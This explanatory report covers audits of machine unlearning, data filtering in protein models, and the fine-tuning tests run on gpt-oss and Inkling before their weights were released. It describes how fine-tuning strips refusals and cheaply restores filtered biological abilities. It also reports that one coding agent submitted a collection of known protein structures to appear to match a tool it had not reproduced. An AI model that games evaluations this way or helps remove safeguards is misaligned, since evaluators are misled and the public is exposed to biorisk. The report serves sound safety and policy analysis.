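The audits so far assume that the developer ran the unlearning procedure. But companies have ignored deletion requests before. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, and Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, as examples. A dishonest developer can satisfy tests of a model's outputs without deleting anything. In experiments reported in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026), deceptive submissions passed three such tests about 97% of the time.

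Zhou and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the model instead. The auditor runs the original and unlearned models in software that records their activations, then compares four things for each supposedly forgotten item:

- which internal units respond most strongly to it
- how far its activations have moved
- whether its nearest neighbours among other examples are still the same
- how closely it still fits with examples of its own class

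The auditor makes the same comparisons for an equal number of retained items, so that a general change in the model does not count as forgetting. Shuffling the labels "forgotten" and "retained" shows how large a difference chance would produce. The auditor accepts the deletion claim only if the second-largest of the four differences, each measured against its own chance variation, exceeds that level, so one odd measurement is not enough.

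On image classifiers, this method gave the right verdict on genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. In one comparison, leaving out the retained items cut accuracy from 99.1% to 84.2% for classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for images.

The audit was much less reliable at catching partial deletion. When the developer removed only three quarters of the requested data before retraining, the auditor still accepted 84% of class requests and 65% of image requests. The method also requires the original model and trustworthy recording software, and nobody has shown that it works on language models. Changed activations may not mean that the knowledge is gone. RMU, for example, corrupts activations without removing the knowledge, so an RMU model might well pass this kind of test.

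The developer could instead use cryptography or secure hardware to prove that it ran the unlearning procedure. This fits Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that auditors can check only the procedure, but other researchers have found ways to forge some of these proofs. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that developers have to design unlearning systems to produce verifiable evidence, because even honest retraining from scratch does not show an outsider that the data was deleted.

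### How an audit can expose other people's data

Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) prove in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that, for convex models, a general-purpose audit based only on queries cannot reliably catch incomplete unlearning without also revealing who is in the retained data. They assume an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the rest of the training data.

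Those people never asked for deletion, and the audit isn't about them. But if a retained record resembles the deleted ones, it affects the model's answers in a similar way. Queries that are good at detecting the deleted records are then also good at detecting the similar one. For large datasets, the trade-off is approximately

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

Here α is the chance of passing a dishonest developer, α′ is the chance of failing an honest one, and β is the auditor's advantage over guessing whether a particular record is in the retained data. The number κ measures how closely the two questions are linked:

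κ = |ρ| / (1 − h) × a / b

The alignment ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how similarly the retained record and the deleted data affect the model. The sizes of their effects are a and b, and h is the fraction of the unlearning that the developer carried out. At a given level of accuracy, catching a developer who did 90% of the unlearning exposes more than catching one who did none, because the auditor has to detect a weaker signal.

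For most records, ρ is near zero and the auditor learns little. The records at risk are the few that closely resemble the deleted ones, and the risk is greater when the deletion request is small. For requests of up to 10% of the data, Tang and colleagues found a β of at least 0.2 × (1 − α − α′) for the most exposed records. If the error rates α and α′ are both 5%, this minimum is 0.18, which would raise the auditor's chance of guessing membership correctly from 50% to about 59%.

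The proof does not cover neural networks, but experiments on small ones showed the same pattern. None of the obvious remedies is enough on its own. Adding noise to the answers hides retained records but also hides incomplete unlearning, and the auditor can cancel out the noise with more queries. Allowing only queries that reveal nothing about retained records would require telling the auditor which records were retained. Training with differential privacy limits the leak but also weakens the audit.

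### How often to inspect and how much to fine

Since no test is certain, a regulator has to decide how much testing is worth paying for. Lin and colleagues model this as a game between an operator, who chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and an auditor, who chooses how many tests to run. Neither sees the other's choice in advance.

The operator chooses ε, and a larger ε means weaker deletion and a more accurate model. The operator's benefit from the model is

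u(ε) = −G s² / ε

where s is the share of the training data that people want deleted and G is a constant for the model. The auditor runs m tests at a cost of c each, and imposes a fine p if any test finds a problem. By the definition of unlearning, a test with no false alarms must miss with probability at least e^(−ε) when δ is negligible. The model assumes that the auditor has the best possible test and that the tests are independent, which makes the probability of detection

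D = 1 − e^(−mε)

An operator who is caught pays the fine and must also unlearn to a required level, ε₀. The expected payoffs are

operator: u(ε) − D × (p + u(ε) − u(ε₀))

auditor: γ₁ (pD − mc) − γ₂ ε

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the auditor cares about fine revenue, net of costs, and about thorough deletion. Because the operator cannot see m before choosing ε, the auditor cannot influence that choice and simply keeps testing until another test would cost more than it brings in. This gives

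m = ln(pε / c) / ε

if pε is greater than c, and no tests otherwise. Lin and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. In it, ε satisfies

((p + G s² / ε₀) ε − G s²) × ln(pε / c) = G s²

The table solves these equations using constants from the paper's simulation (G = 2,000, ε₀ = 0.1 and c = 1).

| Fine | Share of data to delete | Operator's ε | Number of tests | Chance of detection |
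|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.20 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 40 | 5% | 0.10 | 14.0 | 74% |

Higher fines improve deletion, but with diminishing returns. Raising the fine from 10 to 20 lowers ε by about 0.06, while a further increase of 20 lowers it by only about 0.04. If fines are too low, an auditor cannot recover the cost of a test and will not run it.

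Lin and colleagues also find that the auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because an operator with more data to remove unlearns less thoroughly and is easier to catch. With these constants, the number of tests falls only from 7.4 to 7.1, which would be a weak reason to cut a regulator's budget.

In the model, announcing the number of tests in advance always gives the auditor a higher payoff, because the operator then responds to the announcement. But if the auditor gives enough weight to revenue, announcing leads to fewer tests and a higher ε, which means weaker deletion.

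The model's assumptions favour the auditor. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' results suggest that real tests are far weaker than the best possible one, and several tests of the same model are likely to miss the same things. False alarms could also lead to undeserved fines. If seven independent tests each had a 5% false alarm rate, a rule that punished any failure would fine a perfect operator 30% of the time. Even without false alarms, the operator in the first row of the table does better than the required ε₀ of 0.1 and still faces a 40% chance of a fine. A workable rule would fine operators only when a confidence bound shows that their ε is above the required level. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, so the numbers are no guide to actual fines.

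### When the weights are public

Once the weights are public, auditors can run the model themselves, so the developer cannot alter the answers before they see them. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that unlearning methods based on special prompts or on controlling how the model picks its words leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can recover the original information.

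A thousand people running the same membership test on the same weights learn little more than one person would. Most of the stronger audits also need the training data, the original model or a retrained one, and the developer usually hasn't published any of these.

Publishing the original model would make some of these comparisons possible, but it would also release the data that the developer was supposed to delete. The same problem arises when someone asks for a record to be deleted after a model is public. The developer can unlearn the record and publish a new version, but people can keep the old one and compare the two. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) finds that access to both versions increases the privacy risk, so publishing the new version could draw attention to the record it was meant to protect.

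People whose data stays in the model are also more exposed, because the developer cannot limit queries by anyone who has downloaded the weights. Penalties are somewhat less effective too. In Lin and colleagues' model, an operator who fails an inspection has to unlearn properly, but a developer cannot do that to copies on other people's computers. The inspection therefore needs to come before release, while an auditor can still examine the original model and the training records under confidentiality, and the developer can still retrain.

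## What it costs to restore missing abilities in filtered protein models

The strongest audits of unlearning compare the model with one that never trained on the removed material, but developers rarely have such a model. In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and several other organisations published a study in which they trained a family of protein models, some with viral proteins and some without (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They measured how much ability the filtered models lacked, then how much computation it took to restore it.

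Pretraining data filtering means leaving material out of a model's main training run so that the model never learns it. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. Two prominent biological models were trained on filtered data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and those of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

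*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that both exclusions weakened the models on tasks involving viruses. Some of the same researchers had already fine-tuned Evo 2 and improved its predictions about human viruses. However, they had no version trained on the excluded genomes to compare it with, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

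### A filtered model as a baseline for unlearning

Training from scratch on filtered data gives a developer the kind of model that exact unlearning is supposed to produce. The model has no suppressed knowledge of the excluded material, so fine-tuning has to teach it any missing ability, though what it learned from related material that passed the filter may help.

A filtered model of the same size and design also provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from counts of fine-tuning steps. An auditor can use it to calculate a ratio:

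r = cost of restoring the unlearned model / cost of restoring the filtered model

If restoring an ability takes 2 units of computation in the unlearned model and 20 in the filtered one, r is 0.1, and the unlearned model has probably kept much of what unlearning was meant to remove. If r is close to 1, an attacker is little better off than if the developer had never used the data. A value above 1 may only mean that unlearning damaged the model. Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering rather than unlearning, so their results supply the denominator of r, the computation needed to restore the ability in a filtered model.

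### How the study worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, learns by filling in hidden letters in these strings. Many other tools build on it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counts 1,196 biological models, of which 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, often ESM-2.

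Maiwald and colleagues trained new models with the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens. The full dataset had nearly 50 million protein sequences from a public database. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, 4.8% of the total. The next removed only the viral proteins, 0.9% of the total. Two narrower filters removed proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes and from viruses that infect humans.

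The forget domain was viral proteins and the retain domain was all other proteins. This boundary is much clearer than the one around hazardous knowledge in text, because the database records which organism each protein comes from.

The study had three tests. In the first, the models filled in hidden amino acids in proteins held out of training. In the second, they ranked mutations by likely effect, and the team compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. In the third, the team used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

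### Larger models lost more

The table compares filtered models with unfiltered models of the same size on viral proteins. Prediction loss is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, and a positive change means worse predictions. The last column gives the change in rank correlation with laboratory results. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model size | Prediction loss, viral proteins removed | Prediction loss, close relatives removed too | Mutation ranking, viral proteins removed |
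|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.259 | −0.124 |

An increase of x nats multiplies the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct amino acid by e^(−x). At 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins therefore lowered that probability by about 16%, and removing their close relatives as well lowered it by about 23%. In the 8-million-parameter model, both reductions were less than 1%.

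The gap grew because larger unfiltered models made better use of the viral data. From the smallest to the largest size, the mutation-ranking score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for filtered ones. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23. A developer who tested a filter only on a small model would therefore underestimate its effect on the full-sized one.

The losses were also very uneven across viral families. When the team removed only viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in prediction loss in the largest model. They were also the only family where the team could be confident that the mutation rankings had become worse, and the rankings for some other families hardly changed. An average over the forget domain can therefore hide groups of viruses that the filter barely affected, much as an average retain score can hide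 a collapse in one subject.

### Showing that other abilities stayed the same

On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the average prediction loss by no more than 0.008 nats at any size. Besides reporting no significant difference, Maiwald and colleagues tested whether the true change was within their chosen margin of 0.02 nats either way, equivalent to a change of about 2% in the probability of the correct amino acid.

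If d is the true average change, the method tries to reject two claims separately:

d ≥ +0.02

d ≤ −0.02

If the data contradict both claims, d must be between the two limits, apart from a small chance of error. At the usual 5% level, this test is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for d is inside the margin. With 3,000 non-viral proteins, the study rejected both claims (p < 3 × 10⁻¹²).

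As with the one-sided test for retain sets, a model cannot pass merely because the sample was small. This test is two-sided, which suits a claim that an ability is unchanged, because an unexpected improvement is also a change.

The smallest model's loss of 0.006 nats on viral proteins was statistically significant, but it falls within the same margin that the study used to define a negligible change on non-viral proteins. By that standard, filtering made little practical difference to the model's viral predictions.

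A developer who reports retained abilities this way should explain why a change as large as the margin would not matter to users. The average can also hide damage to proteins close to the forget domain, which are the protein equivalent of boundary questions. The widest filter removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, roughly 4% of the training data, because they resembled viral ones. If such proteins made up 4% of the test sample and each lost 0.15 nats while the rest lost nothing, the average would change by only 0.006 nats.

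The study also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so testing 3,000 proteins shows how much the result varies between proteins but not between repeated training runs.

### Turning computation into money

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral data and recorded when each first matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They define recovery cost as the computation used up to that point. Because they tested the models only at intervals, they report each cost as a range.

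The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to fill in viral proteins, which took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, can perform at most 989 × 10¹² operations per second at the precision the team used, and they assumed that fine-tuning would achieve 34% of that. One processor would then perform

0.34 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 = 1.21 × 10¹⁸

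operations in an hour, or 1.21 exaFLOPs. At 4 dollars an hour, the conversion is

| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 14 exaFLOPs | 24 exaFLOPs |
| H100 time | about 12 hours | about 20 hours |
| Cost | 47 dollars | 79 dollars |

Starting from exactly 14 exaFLOPs gives 46 dollars, so the published 47 presumably comes from an unrounded figure.

By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 3-billion-parameter model from scratch would have taken about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or roughly $19,000 at the same prices. Restoring the missing ability cost less than 0.5% of that.

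The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, a nearly fivefold increase in size, the cost rose by a factor of three to six. If cost stayed proportional to size, restoring a model 100 times as large would cost about 8,000 dollars. That is a long extrapolation from a few small models, but a cost of that order would not stop a well-funded group.

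Recovery cost is a more useful audit measure than a statement that a model is "tamper-resistant", because a reader can compare it with what an attacker could afford. An audit that reports it also needs to state the ability, the standard for calling it restored, and the kinds of attack the auditor tried. In this study, the standard was an average, so on individual sets of laboratory measurements the restored models could still be as much as 0.136 below the unfiltered ones in rank correlation.

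The figure may also be too high or too low. Maiwald and colleagues tried one general approach, so a cheaper one may exist. But they left out the cost of finding suitable data, and the price of one successful run does not include wages or failed attempts.

### How filtering compares with unlearning

The ESM-2 study did not include an unlearned model, so the best comparison comes from language models. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Its stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The study found no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

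*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on relevant biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. One such method, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, as RMU does. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid its protection. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, because the articles could not teach them the missing material.

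The team tested their own safeguard, and outside testers have often overturned developers' results for other methods. The claim is more plausible here because filtering does not depend on hiding knowledge the model already has, but *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that different attacks might do better.

The advantage looks much smaller when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest fine-tuning runs took about 10 hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia processor, and cost about 50 dollars. They treat a run of that length as enough to undo the filtering. If full restoration took twice as long, the computation would still cost only about 100 dollars. The six-operations rule gives about 12.6 exaFLOPs (6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million), slightly below the range for the largest protein model.

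Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, gave the most favourable interpretation in a University of Oxford news release (2025), saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Deep Ignorance* itself is more cautious and acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very many, because someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. Filtering is clearly more durable than unlearning, but computing cost alone will deter few people who have the data and know how to use it.

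Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot help with a finished model. A developer who also wants a complete version normally has to train a second model, although some newer methods produce both versions from one training run.

### What an attacker still needs

The difficulty of getting fine-tuning data differs greatly between the two studies. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues say most of the relevant sequences are already public. For language models, *Deep Ignorance* suggests that good fine-tuning data may be the main obstacle. Its attacks used 24,453 biology documents that Li and colleagues had already collected, and the paper estimates that building a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. However, nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to succeed.

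An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered language model if they can supply the missing information as text. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

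*Deep Ignorance* points out that if a search tool can find the text, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is good for single facts but weaker for tasks that require combining many documents. Filtering may have a similar weakness in protein models that look up related sequences while they run. ESM-2 does not look up sequences, so the study could not test this possibility.

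Restoring missing abilities is coming to require less skill. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that language models can help people remove safeguards from biological models. It describes data filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers rather than block them.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested the related ability of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) to build a working version of a published biological tool. Each agent was given the tool's training data and either the paper about it or just the abstract, and had 12 hours on one processor without internet access.

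Each attempt to reproduce the two simpler tools cost about $13 for one and $19 for the other on average, including the agent's fees. On the tool that designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's main score with the full paper and 101% with only the abstract. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 92% with the full paper. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One appeared to match it, but had submitted a collection of known protein structures instead of a model that could generate new ones.

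These scores probably overstate the agents' general ability. Each score covers only one measure, which the agents could optimise for, and the agents may have memorised published code. Building a tool is also a different task from restoring an ability that a filter removed. But the results make it risky for developers to assume that people who want to modify a biological model lack the expertise. Closed models may refuse to help, as Claude Fable 5 did in this study, but the open-weight models attempted the task.

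The agents also received ready-to-use training data. If computation costs tens of dollars and software can supply much of the skill, the difficulty of getting data becomes the barrier that developers and governments have the best chance of preserving.

### Restricting the data instead of the weights

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) also finds filtering weak as a standalone measure and calls for stronger protections for open-weight biological models.

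Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for controlling the data. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The next would cover general sequence and structure data from viruses that infect eukaryotes. Higher levels would cover data linking viruses to properties such as transmissibility, and the highest would cover data on variants more dangerous than those known in nature.

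Researchers would use the most sensitive data in trusted research environments, where they would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. If someone trained a model on the most hazardous data, its weights would have to stay inside too, since publishing them could release much of what the restrictions were meant to protect.

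Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls could make open release easier to justify, because people who downloaded a filtered model would lack the data to restore its missing abilities. The ESM-2 results give this some support. At 650 million parameters, the narrower filters mainly weakened predictions for the virus families they removed and had little effect on others. The models seemed to need data from a family to predict it well, so withholding that data should make the missing abilities harder to restore.

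The protection would be incomplete. Further training on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, restored part of the largest filtered model's ability to rank viral mutations. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data on what viruses do is more hazardous than sequences alone, but acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences. If larger models can infer more from ordinary sequences, the levels will need revising.

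The proposal also applies to newly created data, before it becomes generally available. The public sequences that made restoring the ESM-2 models so cheap would remain available. Filtering out public data makes a model less capable by default, but developers should not count on that data being hard to find.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend lifting restrictions on new data for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing helps public health. Once researchers around the world have copied that data, no government can restrict it again, and it becomes easier to restore the missing abilities of every open model whose developer had filtered the data out.

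## How gpt-oss and Inkling were tested before their weights were released

Fine-tuning can undo most unlearning and restore much of what filtering leaves out, so a developer who plans to publish weights needs to know what the model could do after fine-tuning. OpenAI measured this for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models, measured it for Inkling, released in July 2026. Neither company reports unlearning its model, but both assumed that some users would remove the safety training and compared the altered models with ones that people could already download. A developer who took the same approach to an unlearned model would have to show that the unlearning withstands an attack.

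### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before gpt-oss, developers who published weights often estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure only the released version, which an attacker can change. They therefore attacked a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

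OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. It also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. Both stages used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the better answers. OpenAI tracks the risk that AI could speed up AI research, but it left this risk out of these tests because gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

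The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and at least $1 million for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 processor-hours. At the $4 an hour assumed in the protein study, that would cost about $8.4 million.

The team tested whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High", OpenAI's threshold for capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. For comparison, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. o3 is a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The team also tested whether gpt-oss would go well beyond existing open models, comparing it with three Chinese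 models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The table gives the main biology results.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts; no clear difference from the open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below the experts; about level with Kimi K2 |
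| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below the experts; slightly above DeepSeek |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts; clearly above the open models |

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on the practical know-how questions and did worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with a web browser. The fine-tuned model was less reliable than o3 in SecureBio's wider assessment, which included design tasks and manual attempts to elicit harmful answers.

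The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, and in most tests those models had no browser, although an attacker could have improved them too.

The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The team tested these with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a network. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

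The model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and these weaknesses can disappear as models improve. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes that by April 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. The gpt-oss results are therefore a poor guide to what a new open model could do.

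### What the study found about data filtering

OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the gpt-oss training data, especially material on hazardous biology, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To test whether the cut had weakened gpt-oss in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores for which OpenAI had not made that cut. They trained both models to comply with unsafe requests. The two scored about the same in biology, which suggests that halving the data had not weakened gpt-oss.

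This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering had a large and fairly durable effect. However, *Deep Ignorance* tried to remove all the relevant documents, whereas halving a dataset still leaves many on each subject. The OpenAI comparison was also less controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. Casper and colleagues conclude from such mixed results that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers do it, and note that model documentation often omits how much data was removed.

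Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might also gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they did not try it. They acknowledge that putting back the filtered documents might have made the model more capable. Omitting this test matters little if a developer expects the model to pass its safety tests with its knowledge intact, but it would be serious for an unlearned model, because restoring the missing material is the most obvious way to attack it.

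### What the outside reviewers changed

Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and tests, and a one-hour session with the authors. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the highly urgent ones.

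Some of these changes made the attack stronger. The team added training data on finding mistakes in protocols and tried better software for running the model as an agent. They also created the test with unpublished protocols, because the published ones might have been in gpt-oss's training data. For that test, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, and 12 experts with PhDs provided the human scores.

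OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- **Generating several answers and choosing the best in every test.** OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from repeating the rest.
- **Dropping the published-protocol test from its risk threshold.** The reviewers thought the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
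- **Calculating how much an open model could add by answering where closed models refuse.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the calculation would reveal little about malicious requests.

The last reply is reasonable, but it also shows a limit of the study. A closed model may be as capable as an open one and still refuse a real attacker, so comparing their scores on harmless questions does not measure how much the attacker gains from a model that never refuses.

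OpenAI does not describe the other eight recommendations it declined. The outsiders could improve the method, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that gpt-oss had not reached High.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Inkling is much larger, with 975 billion parameters, and accepts images and audio as well as text. Thinking Machines tested it and Inkling-Small in three ways.

Thinking Machines' internal tests covered hazardous knowledge and the ability to apply it, general misuse (including tasks where the model used tools), and harmful requests in text, images and audio. The tests of harmful requests used 17 languages and paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar. The company reports that both models' results were similar to those of other open models.

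Four outside organisations also had early access to Inkling:

| Organisation | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Breaches of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognises that it is being tested |

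Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond existing open models, and that where they examined safeguards, they found none meaningfully weaker than those models had. Only FAR.AI's work concerned the kind of knowledge developers usually try to unlearn. Thinking Machines does not say whether FAR.AI could fine-tune the model.

Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests of hazardous abilities. It found that these versions gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and remained comparable to other open models. It concluded from all three kinds of test that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models.

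The attack on Inkling was weaker than OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, whereas OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at the dangerous tasks. The difference matters because Thinking Machines promotes Inkling as a model for others to customise.

Outsiders also have less evidence to check. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the company's conclusion but no scores for hazardous abilities. The company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) also gives no such scores. The Inkling card reports a score of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to known jailbreaks. All nine models in the comparison scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, and the test does not measure how a version without safeguards would behave. The programmer Simon Willison said the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

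### Which other developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten language models released in 2025 that were popular according to download figures from that October. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after tampering. None of the developers mentioned training their models to resist tampering, but six of the ten described some effort to make the training data safer. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them.

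They wrote that, as far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results of this kind. Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study of Inkling, but in much less detail than OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

The survey came too early to cover the leading open models of late 2026. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on 1 December and compared it with several of them, including Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. High scores in such comparisons are not evidence that a developer tested for tampering.

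### Added risk as a standard for release

Both companies relied heavily on added risk:

added risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not

The best argument for this standard is that if an attacker can download an equally useful model, withholding this one protects nobody and deprives researchers, small companies and hospitals of its benefits. Thinking Machines makes a similar argument, adding that defenders already have to deal with models at or above Inkling's level.

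A model that scores no higher than its rivals can still add risk if it is cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or able to interpret a photograph of an experiment. Thinking Machines therefore treats a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities as important but insufficient, and says that it also considered accessibility, customisation and the use of images and audio. Even in compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 GB of processor memory, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80 GB processor. Far more people could therefore run gpt-oss-120b, so it would pose more risk if the two models had equally dangerous capabilities.

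The main objection is that every release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. Suppose b₀ is the score of the best open model on some test of dangerous ability, and a new model passes if it exceeds the current best by no more than t points. Each model that passes can become the next baseline, so after n releases

bₙ ≤ b₀ + n t

If open models start at 50 points, the tolerance is 3 and serious danger begins at 80, ten releases, each 3 points higher than the last, can reach the danger level without any of them failing. Measurement error could hide each 3-point rise, since some of the margins of error in the gpt-oss study were several points wide.

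SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek, then the best open model available for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out before OpenAI had finished testing, and in follow-up tests OpenAI found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. Their arrival strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss.

Less than a year later, Inkling met a similar standard with considerably higher general scores. Without tools, it scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 14.9% for gpt-oss-120b. These scores do not measure danger, and the testing conditions may differ, but they show how much the comparison can change between releases.

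A related problem is that if one developer releases a dangerous model without testing it, the next can truthfully say that a similar model adds little risk. Casper and colleagues found no report of tampering tests for Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1, two of the model families that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss.

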